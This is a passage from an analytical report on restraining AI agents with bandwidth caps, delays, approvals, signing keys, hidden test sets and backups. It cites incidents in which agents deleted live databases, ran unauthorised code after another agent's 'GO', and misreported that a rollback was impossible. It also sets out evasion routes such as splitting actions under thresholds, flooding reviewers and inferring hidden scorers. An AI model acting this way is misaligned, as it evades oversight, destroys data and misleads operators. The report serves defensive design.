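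In its May 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, Anthropic said it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its models' parameters. It expected the limits to eventually become low enough that stealing a model before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had broken into much of the rest of its systems. Anthropic also says that setting up the controls required it to learn how data leaves its systems, which improved its detection of problems.

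The report presents the limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection, in case those become necessary. The ASL-3 standard also does not cover some of the most capable thieves, such as state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. These programmes are the most likely to keep up a theft that takes 93 days.

OpenAI's changes after July 2026 mainly restrict where data can go. It is limiting its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations, enforced by network gateways and separate firewalls that the agents' machines should not be able to reconfigure. It also lists alarms for unusual volumes of traffic. An alarm and a cap work well together, because a thief has to move data more slowly to avoid setting off the alarm.

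Low caps suit a site that stores or trains models better than one that serves customers. At about four bytes per token, the example chip's upper limit of 3,000 tokens per second is roughly 0.1 megabits per second, so ten such chips would fill a 1-megabit connection with ordinary answers. A service with 10,000 chips would need almost 1,000 megabits per second, enough to send out a terabyte in under two and a half hours. The operator could send answers through a separate gateway that passes only text of normal length, and keep the low cap on every other connection. Someone could still hide pieces of the model in the answers, but that would be slower and riskier.

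Bandwidth limits don't stop small secrets from leaking. Even at the lower speed, a stolen password takes milliseconds to send, and so does a message telling an accomplice to start an attack.

### How waiting periods work

A rate limit lets the first action through at once, while a waiting period can stop even that one. If every order takes effect only after a fixed wait, the number of orders that take effect before a stop is at most:

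rate × (response time − waiting period)

A delay prevents all of the damage if it is at least as long as the response time. For this to work, the alarm has to go off when the agent gives the order, not when the damage appears, and stopping the agent has to cancel the orders that are still waiting. A 48-hour delay, like the one Railway extended to its API after the PocketOS deletion, is long enough for a firm that checks its pending deletions every day, but would have been too short for a response as slow as OpenAI's in July.

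Amazon Web Services requires a waiting period before it deletes an encryption key. A customer who loses a key can never again read the data encrypted with it, so deleting a key of a few hundred bits can destroy a whole company's records. The customer schedules the deletion 7 to 30 days ahead, with 30 as the default, and can cancel it until then.

During the wait, AWS refuses to encrypt or decrypt anything with the key. This is useful because programs that still need the key start to fail, and their owners find out while they can still cancel the deletion. But a server that unlocked its disk earlier can keep running on the unlocked copy and may fail only when it restarts. The wait protects the data from permanent loss, but an agent can still cause an immediate outage just by scheduling the deletion.

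Whoever schedules the deletion also chooses the length of the wait, so an agent trying to cause damage would choose the shortest wait, 7 days. Administrators can set a rule that rejects short waits, but it only works if the agent doesn't have permission to change it.

### What trading halts achieve

Stock exchanges have used trading halts for decades, so there is evidence on their effects. A halt stops trades for a fixed time, during which traders can reconsider or cancel their orders.

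One of the shortest trading halts had one of the clearest effects. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply within minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds. When trading resumed, the future's price steadied and soon began to recover. Five seconds is too short for most people to make a decision, but many of the traders were computer programs, which could react in that time. Many individual shares kept falling on other exchanges because the pause did not cover them.

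Longer halts have a mixed record. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. This happened four times in March 2020. On three of those days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt. We can't tell whether the falls would have been worse without the halts.

In January 2016, China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and ended the day's trading after a 7% fall. On 7 January, the market reached the first limit within about 15 minutes of opening and the second within minutes of reopening. Regulators suspended the rule that day, in its first week of use. A common explanation for the falls is the "magnet effect", in which traders who see a halt coming hurry to sell before it starts.

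An agent that knows its limits might react in a similar way. If ten deletions in an hour trigger a pause, it could make its nine most important deletions and stop. Operators could keep the exact threshold secret or vary it, but a waiting period before every deletion leaves no threshold to exploit.

### What the limits cost

Rate limits and delays slow the people who accept them, but attackers choose agents that have neither. Hugging Face had a similar problem when it tried to analyse the July attack. The safety filters on the commercial AI models it first used blocked the work because it included real attack commands. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines. It helped them go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. An agent limited to one event every 30 seconds would have needed almost six days.

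Operators can avoid much of this drawback by setting limits according to the type of action. A defender's agent mostly needs speed for reading records, so the operator can leave reading unrestricted and limit changes. The delay can also depend on whether a change weakens or strengthens security. Switching off a firewall can usually wait an hour, but cancelling a stolen password can't. An attacker could abuse fast protective actions, for example by cancelling every employee's password at once, so these need a rate limit even if they have no waiting period.

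Some tasks leave no time for a delay. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 15 metres in half a second, so its emergency braking cannot wait for a review. In such cases, a simple controller can do the fast work within fixed bounds, and the agent can change only the controller's targets, and only slowly. For example, an agent that manages a building's heating might set a new target temperature every ten minutes, within a range that the thermostat enforces, while the thermostat switches the heating on and off.

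The most common way to waste a delay is probably to let it pass without anyone reviewing the pending action. If an agent schedules a deletion at 6 p.m. on a Friday with a 48-hour wait, the deletion takes effect on Sunday evening, before anyone is back at work. The main attack on Hugging Face began on a Saturday. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week.

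An agent's own pause is no substitute for an imposed delay. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI's staff did not yet know about the attack, so they could not use the pause to intervene.

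Operators can guard against delays in which nobody checks the order by requiring confirmation. The order would lapse at the end of the wait unless somebody confirmed it, rather than take effect unless somebody cancelled it. No order would then go through while everyone was away for the weekend, but the agent would need a person's approval for every delayed order.

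## What if the agent needs an answer or approval it cannot produce?

A scarce external oracle is an outside source of answers or approvals that the agent needs, cannot imitate, and can use only a limited number of times. One example is a person who has to confirm every delayed order.

A scarce external oracle is something outside the AI that answers the AI's questions, but in an older AI safety usage, the oracle is the AI itself. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) defines an oracle AI as a system that only answers questions, so it can affect the world only through the people who use it. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that an oracle AI's answers could still do harm, and describes a version that can choose only from a short list of answers believed to be safe.

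### Three conditions

An oracle restrains an agent only if three conditions hold. The agent must need the oracle's answer, since otherwise it can act without it. It must be unable to forge or predict the answer. The number of times it can ask must also be limited, since otherwise it can keep asking until it gets the answer it wants or learns how the oracle decides.

An oracle that an agent cannot forge can still reveal too much. In the experiments in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), a scorer on an isolated system rated the agents' work, and regular scans found no sign that its secrets had leaked. But its feedback included one number per cycle, and according to the paper, an agent could work out the scoring formula from those numbers over a very long run. The formula used four features of the work. If a score is a weighted sum of four features that the agent can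 measure, the agent can calculate all the weights from exact scores for four suitably different pieces of work, then predict every later score without using the scorer.

| Oracle | What is scarce | If the agent doesn't need it | If the agent can forge or predict it | If the agent can ask without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approver | Attention | It uses a login that needs no approval | It answers its own requests | It wears the reviewer down |
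| Signing key in separate hardware | Signatures that someone has checked | It uses an account that accepts unsigned orders | It signs its own orders | It gets a signature for anything |
| Physical experiment | Time, equipment and materials | It acts without the result | It calculates the result | It tries everything at once in many laboratories |
| Hidden test set | Cases the agent knows nothing about | It goes into use without passing | It already has the answers | It learns the answers from its scores |

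### One reviewer and 400 requests an hour

A reviewer who spends 3 minutes on each request can handle 20 an hour. If an agent makes 400 requests an hour, the reviewer can check 5% of them.

If an agent makes 400 approval requests an hour and its one reviewer can check 20, human approval limits the agent only if the other 380 wait. The agent can then take at most 20 actions an hour that need approval. After an eight-hour day, 3,040 requests are left, which would take the reviewer another 152 hours. To keep up, the firm could hire 19 more reviewers or have the one it has spend 9 seconds on each request. It could also let the unread requests through, which would add no expense at first.

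*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that many firms will let unchecked work through because automation keeps getting cheaper while expert checking does not. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) similarly says that software companies often budget for AI licences before budgeting for people to check the output.

A firm can also require approval only for actions that look risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends its reviewer five actions a day with one that sends 500. At 3 minutes each, five actions take 15 minutes to review and 500 take 25 hours. But people disagree about which actions are risky. When reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by hand, their agreement was only 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

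### How closely people look

These sums assume that a reviewer who sees a dangerous request will reject it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this assumption in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it.

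The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, since the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these prompts with auto mode, in which an AI classifier reviews each action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, however long the session had lasted.

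A classifier avoids the fatigue that affects human reviewers, but an agent may get several attempts to pass it. The safety company Apollo Research built attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses, and the improved classifier still missed 7% of them. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate in ordinary use. If each attempt had an independent 7% chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 20% of the time in three attempts and about 77% of the time in twenty. Auto mode limits repeated attempts by returning to human approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

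Surveys and records of real work also suggest that many approvals involve little checking. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% said the same. Reading every line of a program can still miss a command the agent ran while writing it, because the command may leave no trace in the code.

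Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of at least one security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which they did because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more actions without close review. The developers were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general.

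*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used records rather than people's own accounts to study 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Between the earlier and later halves of each reviewer's record, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews asking for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of the reviews to the last.

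The agents may have improved during those months, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly and say they cannot establish the cause. But approval of changes written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers did not become more lenient in general.

Careless approval has contributed to real losses. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a prompt may ask to run a script by name without showing its contents.

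### Making approvals worth something

People seem to review requests more carefully when they get fewer of them and each contains more information. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Most prompts concern routine commands, so a high approval rate is partly reasonable, and users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes approving a whole plan as one way to reduce fatigue. But the agent may depart from an approved plan, so a separate program has to block any step the plan didn't include.

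An operator can also test the reviewer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting proposals that are wrong but harmless, and blocking them before they take effect if the reviewer approves them. It also recommends recording how long reviewers take and how often they reject or edit a proposal. A reviewer who misses most of the planted errors barely limits the agent, so the operator should treat the agent as if it worked without approval.

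Some tools try to predict future permissions from past ones. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to keep moving. A tool that learned from such approvals would give the agent more freedom because its user was tired or had stopped reading the requests.

The simplest protection is to cap requests at the number the reviewer can read and queue the rest. If the cap is 20 an hour, an agent that has used all 20 cannot get another approval that hour by asking again, so it has a reason to save its requests for actions that matter.

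### A signing key the agent cannot use

According to *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026), an approval protects an action only if it meets two conditions: someone who controls the agent cannot produce the approval, and the approval covers exactly the action that then takes place. A "yes" in the agent's own chat window may fail the first condition, however attentive the reviewer is, because the agent may be able to write there. A one-time code fails the second because it is not tied to a particular payment.

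A digital signature can pass both tests if the private key stays in separate hardware. This could be the user's phone or a hardware security module, a device that signs messages without releasing its key. Fokou notes that the software such a module protects can neither change it nor look inside it. The design by Kodathala and colleagues works in four steps:

1. The agent sends its request to a separate server, which holds the logins needed to carry it out.
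2. The server puts the request into a standard form and uses that to write a summary for the user. The agent can add an explanation, but the server marks it as untrusted.
3. If the user approves, the phone signs a code calculated from the full request. Changing any detail of the request would change the code.
4. The server checks the signature and carries out the stored request once.

If the agent changes a payment amount after the user approves it, the signature no longer matches. Chip licences rely on signatures in much the same way.

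An agent that can send requests to the signing device may get valid signatures without ever seeing the key, so keeping the key secret is not enough. A device can also sign far more requests than anyone could read. The scarcity has to come from something the agent cannot do, such as touching a sensor on the phone for each signature. An operator could also limit the device to, say, ten signatures a day.

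If a person has to approve each signature, the protection the key gives depends on how carefully that person checks each request. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, flooding the approver with requests still worked about half the time. The simulations used a simple model of a person and no human participants, so we can infer little about real users from that rate, but Anthropic's testers demonstrated the same weakness.

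The phone also signs requests without displaying them, so the user relies on the page that summarizes the request. If the agent controls that page, it can show a harmless request and get a signature for a different one. In the team's experiments, a phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted confirmation window on the agent's own computer. The phone would make a difference if the agent took over that computer, as one of OpenAI's agents did with its virtual machine in July 2026.

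### A hidden test with a provable guarantee

Nobody can calculate how much attention a reviewer has left. With a hidden test set, scarcity gives a guarantee that anyone can work out.

Suppose a firm asks an agent to improve a program that detects fraud, and will use a new version only if it does well on 10,000 hidden cases. A separate server holds the correct answers. The agent submits a version, learns whether it passed, and uses that result to choose the next version. After many rounds, the agent may have a version that fits these 10,000 cases unusually well but is no better at detecting fraud in other cases, which statisticians call overfitting.

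For a version chosen without any knowledge of the test, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the error. If the test has n cases drawn independently at random, the chance that the score differs from the true accuracy by more than ε is at most:

2 × e^(−2nε²)

This no longer applies directly once the agent has used the test's answers to choose a version. But k yes/no answers can form at most 2ᵏ different sequences. Everything else the agent knows is independent of the hidden cases, so each sequence leads to one final version, and the agent can end up with at most 2ᵏ versions. The chance that at least one of them has a misleading score is at most the sum of their separate chances, 2ᵏ × 2 × e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability d and solving for ε gives:

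ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/d)) ÷ 2n)

With probability at least 1 − d, the final version's score is within ε of its true accuracy. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proves the general principle behind this, and *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) uses the same kind of argument for machine learning competitions.

With 10,000 cases and d = 0.05, the guarantee weakens as follows:

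| Yes/no answers given | Largest error, with 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 100 | 6.0 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 18.7 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 58.9 percentage points |

The guarantee holds regardless of the agent's capability or computing power, because the proof depends only on the number of answers the agent received. The firm would need about 95,000 cases to give 1,000 answers while keeping the error at 6 points.

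Exact scores use up the test much faster than yes/no answers. A score on 10,000 cases can take 10,001 values, so it can reveal as much information as 13.3 yes/no answers. After 100 exact scores, the error is guaranteed only to be at most 21.5 points.

This weakness appears in simulation as well as in the proof. Blum and Hardt simulated a contestant who submits random guesses, keeps those that score better than average, and combines them by majority vote. They calculated the public score on 4,000 cases and held out another 8,000. The combined answers scored much better than chance on the public cases, but no better than chance on the held-out ones. The error from this method grows in proportion to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of public cases, so four times as many submissions double it.

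Organisers can keep a test useful for longer by revealing less about its hidden data. Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, gives a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old score, so failed attempts reveal very little. Dwork and colleagues propose a method that usually only confirms that a result from the training data also holds on the hidden data. If the result doesn't hold, the method gives a figure with random noise added.

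No method lets a test be reused without limit. Dwork and colleagues cite proofs that, under a common assumption from cryptography, no efficient method can use a test of n examples to accurately answer many more than n² questions from an adversary who adapts each question to earlier answers. Ordinary users come nowhere near this worst case. Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in a competition with 1,785 scored submissions from 200 teams. Designers of a safety test should still assume the worst case, because an agent may be trying to pass a test it should fail.

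The limit must also cover all agents that can share answers. Ten agents that get 100 yes/no answers each can pool 1,000, which raises the guaranteed error from 6.0 to 18.7 points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds a similar problem with the Ladder, where the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

The guarantee only means that the score is accurate for cases like those in the test. An agent that recognises a safety test could behave well on all 10,000 cases and act differently afterwards.

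### Experiments that more computing cannot hurry

A server can score a hidden test in seconds, but a physical experiment may take months. The essay *When Bits Hit Atoms* argues that the physical world will therefore always be the bottleneck for AI that has to deal with it. Adding chips does not speed up physical processes, and nobody can reset a physical system and try again, as they can with a simulation.

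The shortest possible time for a research project depends on how many experiments have to follow one another:

minimum time = number of dependent rounds × length of one round

A round is dependent if nobody can plan it without the previous result. If an agent needs 12 dependent rounds and each takes a week, the project takes at least 12 weeks, however fast the agent thinks between them.

Experiments that don't depend on each other can run at the same time. Suppose an agent has to test 1,000 chemical compounds and each test takes a week. One laboratory testing them one at a time would need about 19 years, but 100 laboratories would need ten weeks. If a simulation first ruled out 90% of the compounds, the 100 laboratories could test the rest in one week.

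The essay is therefore right about the single experiment, but it goes too far if it means that more computing can't speed up physical research much. In this example, simulation and parallel work cut 19 years to a week. They help least when each step depends on the last or when the process is slow, as when testing whether a coating survives ten years in seawater. Engineers can speed up such a test with heat or extra salt, but they need slower tests to confirm that the shortcut predicts real wear. Simulations have a similar weakness, because they are least reliable for materials and conditions that nobody has measured.

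Having to run experiments restricts only agents that need new knowledge about the physical world. An agent doesn't need a laboratory if it wants to delete a database or copy its own parameters, or if it can use published results. The operator can't slow down physical processes but can control access to the laboratory. If a person has to approve every order for materials or equipment time, the agent can't rent 100 laboratories on its own.

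An agent that controls a measuring instrument can forge its readings. Forged readings won't give the agent a compound that works, but they may convince people that a dangerous compound is safe. If other decisions depend on the result, the instrument should sign its readings with a key the agent cannot use, or a laboratory the agent cannot access should repeat the experiment.

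## How can actions that cannot be undone be restricted?

Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a customer database, cannot be undone. Operators can make an agent get outside permission before it takes such an action, or they can change its environment so that fewer of its actions are permanent.

Operators can require permission for permanent actions only if they know in advance which actions are permanent, and people and software often disagree about that. Changing the environment so that fewer actions are permanent usually protects more, because a good backup helps even if nobody foresaw the deletion.

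### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's actions into four classes: those with no effect on the outside world, those that can be undone exactly, those that can only be compensated for, and those that are permanent. The scheme is meant for agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task, but it works equally well for mistakes.

| Action | Class | How to reverse it | What could make it worse |
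|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | No effect | Nothing to reverse | The agent passes on what it read |
| Renaming a file | Exactly undoable | Restore the old name | The new name overwrites another file |
| Refunding a payment | Compensable | Charge the customer again | The customer refuses to pay |
| Sending an email | Compensable | Send a correction | The email contained a secret |

Zhai and colleagues also list a settled financial transaction as permanent, so a refund may move into that class once the money has arrived.

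Their cost principle describes what it takes to correct an action that conflicts with a later instruction. An action with no effect needs no correction, and one that can be undone exactly needs only the undo step. A compensable action always leaves some cost, however capable the agent is. After a permanent action, the agent can no longer fully meet the later instruction.

All of this is true by definition, as stated in the short proof. A compensable action is defined as one with no exact inverse, and a permanent action as one with no practical compensation, so better planning cannot change the result. The principle doesn't help with the hard part, which is deciding which class a real action belongs to.

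Zhai and colleagues also claim that if an agent takes n actions, on average at least (1 − r) × n of them would cause an unavoidable loss if they turned out to be wrong. Here r is their reversibility ratio, the share of the agent's tools whose actions have no effect or can be undone exactly.

Suppose an agent has 12 tools and 9 of them are harmless or exactly undoable. The ratio is 0.75, so the minimum number of actions that are neither harmless nor exactly undoable is 0.25 × 20 = 5 out of 20. That is correct if the agent uses every tool equally often. But an agent that reads 19 files and sends one email takes only one such action, and an agent that sends 20 emails takes 20. The bound doesn't follow from the definitions because the ratio ignores how often the agent uses each tool. An operator would get a better estimate from a record of what the agent does.

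Knowing the classes can still save work. In tests with simulated tools, the team changed the instructions partway through a task. Restarting the task discarded an average of 11.4 completed steps per run, while going back only to the first conflicting action discarded 0.8. An AI judge gave the results similar scores, 3.17 and 3.07 out of 5.

### Labelling 536 tools

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) uses five classes, adding "hard to recover" for actions that can be reversed only with another person's help, an outside process or unlimited effort. It also defines exact restoration more strictly. There must be a full record of the earlier state and an agent or user who already has permission to restore it, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An email that deliberately gives information to outsiders is therefore irreversible in this scheme, although Zhai and colleagues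 call a sent email compensable.

They labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They judged that 333 of the tools change nothing and that 115 have irreversible effects, which is more than half of the 203 that change anything. These labels are drafts written with the help of AI.

MCP lets a tool's supplier attach hints, such as "read-only" or "destructive". When Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes, the result differed from their own label for 118 of 481 comparable tools (25%). The most worrying disagreements were over 10 tools that they had labelled irreversible but that had read-only hints. A system that relied on the hints would let an agent use those tools without asking anyone.

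In a separate check, Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. Only 75 ratings matched the draft labels, and 67 of the other 73 were higher. Neither comparison gives an error rate, because nobody has established the correct class for each tool. Still, disagreement on this scale is reason enough to treat an unlabelled tool as irreversible, as their system does.

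The right class for an action can also depend on details missing from the tool's name. In browser tests, reopening a closed tab restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. A draft in a richer type of editor was lost in all three.

Waghmare and Sufi tested such labels by applying their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an agent. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A simple rule requiring approval for every change would have stopped 18 of these actions, while their system would have stopped all 29. The difference came from web requests, which their system treats as possible leaks once the agent has read data, because the requested address can carry that data out. When they treated web requests as ordinary reading, their system also stopped only 18.

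The same system would have asked for approval 1,904 times in 1,209 harmless runs, about as often as the simple rule. Good labels therefore don't solve the problem of limited reviewer attention. The recordings came from one model, and nobody tested how users would have answered the requests.

### Blocking actions without a way back

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, let a program look for an undo before the agent acts. People first list, for each tool, which other tool reverses or compensates for it. Before each change, the program looks for a complete sequence of undo steps and gives every step a score between 0 and 1:

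- An exact undo scores w, the list-maker's confidence in the entry.
- A compensating step scores w × (1 − loss), where the loss stands for costs such as a cancellation fee.
- An irreversible effect scores 0.

The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. If w is 0.9 and the loss is 0.1, a compensating step scores 0.81 and passes.

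Scoring an action by its weakest step means that one permanent effect is enough to block it. But ten compensating steps that each lose 0.1 also score 0.81, even though their losses add up. The score also wrongly treats doubt about whether an undo will work like a known fee, when an operator might gladly accept a 10% fee but not a 10% chance of losing a database.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. The airline score rose from 0.35 to 0.46 with one small model, but the shop score fell from 0.46 to 0.21 with a larger one. POLAR blocked the larger model's attempts to return delivered goods 150 times, though customers may have wanted many of those returns.

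Even the improvements may not come from the search for an undo. The airline list contained no exact undo steps, so a version of POLAR that accepted only those blocked nearly every change. That version raised the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full method. A weak agent that makes many wrong bookings may simply score better when it makes fewer. The study didn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented or how many of its refusals were mistaken, and it never carried out the undo steps to check that they worked.

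### What Replit's and PocketOS's customers got back

An agent can also be wrong about what it can undo. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. During a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted the live database.

According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns the application to an earlier saved state, would not work. In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that Replit had called a rollback impossible because every version of the database was gone, but that "the rollback did work". According to The Stack, Replit had already written in its instructions that rollbacks cover database changes. Lemkin got his data back because a copy existed and he tried to restore it despite the agent's claim.

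Replit then began separating test databases from live ones automatically. This helps more than a better answer from the agent would, because an agent that can reach only the test database cannot delete the live one by mistake.

PocketOS's recovery in April 2026 depended on a copy of its data that the firm didn't know about. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the firm kept its own backups on the same storage volume as the live data, so one command deleted both. Railway later restored the data from a snapshot it had kept itself, according to a customer and a reply in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. By then, Jer Crane and the customers he helped had already lost hours rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

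Backups that the agent can delete do not protect against the agent. They still help if a disk fails, but one mistaken command or stolen login can destroy both the original and the copy. Backups should be kept in a separate account, and no login the agent can reach should be able to delete them, shorten their retention period or delete the key that decrypts them.

Other firms have recovered less. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 an agent running on Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data.

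### Making fewer actions permanent

A snapshot is a copy of a system at one moment. With hourly snapshots, a deletion destroys at most an hour of work, and half an hour on average. Railway also offers point-in-time recovery, which keeps a log of database changes in separate storage so that a customer can restore the database to any moment within the period the log covers.

Fokou proposes taking a snapshot of the affected file or record just before each destructive action. A separate program stores the snapshots where the agent cannot reach them. This uses fewer resources than copying everything, but it works only if the program recognises the action as destructive.

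Restoring an old snapshot can destroy newer work. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a whole file to undo an agent's bad edit, they also erased a colleague's later edit every time. A program that compared the versions could remove the agent's edit and keep the colleague's if the two edits were in different paragraphs. If the agent and the colleague had changed the same line, the program left the decision to a person.

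*EvoUndo* (2026), a study of agents that modify their own software, tested ways to undo one change while keeping a later one. Restoring a full snapshot failed in all 300 attempts. A tailored undo program succeeded in 81% of attempts when the changes affected different parts of the software, but in only 44% when they affected the same part.

Permission to restore backups can also let an agent delete some of them. On Railway, restoring a backup removes every newer one, so an agent could delete many backups by restoring a very old one. Railway does keep the previous volume, which gives the customer another chance to recover data.

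Soft deletion marks data as deleted but erases it only later. Railway's 48-hour delay works this way, as Abdelwahab shows. But a command inside a database can erase every table without deleting the storage volume, and then the delay never starts.

The Amazon storage lock described earlier is a form of write-once storage. If an agent overwrites a locked file, the storage adds a new version and keeps the old one. A firm that saves a 100-gigabyte database every night and locks each copy for 30 days needs about 3 terabytes of storage. The lock has to last longer than it usually takes to notice a mistake. If an agent corrupts records for 31 days before anyone notices, every copy still locked contains some of the damage.

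A lock can also prevent operators from undoing a mistake. If an agent may choose how long to lock files, it could lock ten terabytes of useless data for ten years, and the firm would have to keep paying to store it. It could also lock private data that the firm is legally required to erase. Operators should therefore set the length of the lock themselves.

Staged release limits how many people a permanent action reaches before someone checks the result. Suppose an agent has to email 50,000 customers. If it sends 500 emails first and waits for reactions, a wrong price reaches only 1% of customers. But the first batch can miss rare faults. If a fault affects one customer in 5,000, the chance that none of the first 500 has it is 0.9998⁵⁰⁰, or about 90%. Staging also does not help with an action that the agent cannot divide, such as a single large payment.

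### Payments, messages and other people's machines

Software can restore only what its owner controls. Once an email has arrived, a copy exists on someone else's server, and the recipient may have read it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running between tasks, explains that outside effects often cannot literally be undone because the agent doesn't own them. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey describe any way to roll back an agent's actions.

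The usual remedy is a compensating step. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing long database jobs into small steps, each paired with another that compensates for it. They called such a job a saga. For example, if an agent books a flight and a hotel but cannot get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. If the airline keeps $50, the saga has limited the loss but not fully reversed the booking.

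Designers have to write these steps in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) notes that agents choose their actions as they go, which makes this harder. An agent also needs permission to carry out the compensation later. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that permission for an action should automatically include permission for its compensation. This makes sense for cancelling a hotel booking, but a refund sends out money, so it needs its own limits.

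Restoring an agent to an earlier state without also reversing its effects on the outside world can cause new damage. Suppose an agent pays a supplier and then crashes. If its operator restores a copy saved before the transaction, the agent has no record of the payment and may pay again. To prevent this, the agent can attach a unique number to each payment, and the bank can reject any number it has already seen.

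A firm can remedy some leaks after they happen. It can replace a leaked password, provided nobody has used it yet, but it cannot make a leaked medical diagnosis private again. A control for that kind of information has to stop the message before it is sent, for example by holding it on a separate server until someone approves it.

### Training an agent to avoid side effects

Researchers have also tried to make agents avoid permanent changes by themselves. These methods come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a numerical reward. Relative reachability, by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, subtracts a penalty when an action makes other states of the world harder to reach:

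penalty = (1 ÷ N) × Σ max(R(b, s) − R(x, s), 0)

Here x is the state after the action, b is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing, and the sum covers all N possible states s. R(x, s) is close to 1 if the agent can get from x to s quickly, and 0 if it can never get there. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus the penalty multiplied by β, a weight the designer chooses.

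For example, a cleaning robot's world might have 12 states, 6 of them with an intact vase. If the robot breaks the vase, it can never reach those 6 again. Ignoring travel time, the penalty is 6 ÷ 12 = 0.5. With β = 10, the robot loses 5 points for breaking the vase, so it still breaks the vase if a shortcut earns 6.

Attainable utility preservation, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, considers what the agent could achieve afterwards. Leaving out a scaling factor, the reward is:

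R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

R(s, a) is the task reward for action a in state s. Qᵢ estimates how well the agent could pursue another goal i after the action, or after doing nothing, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it penalises gains in power as well as losses. An agent that made itself an administrator would be penalised because it could then pursue many goals better.

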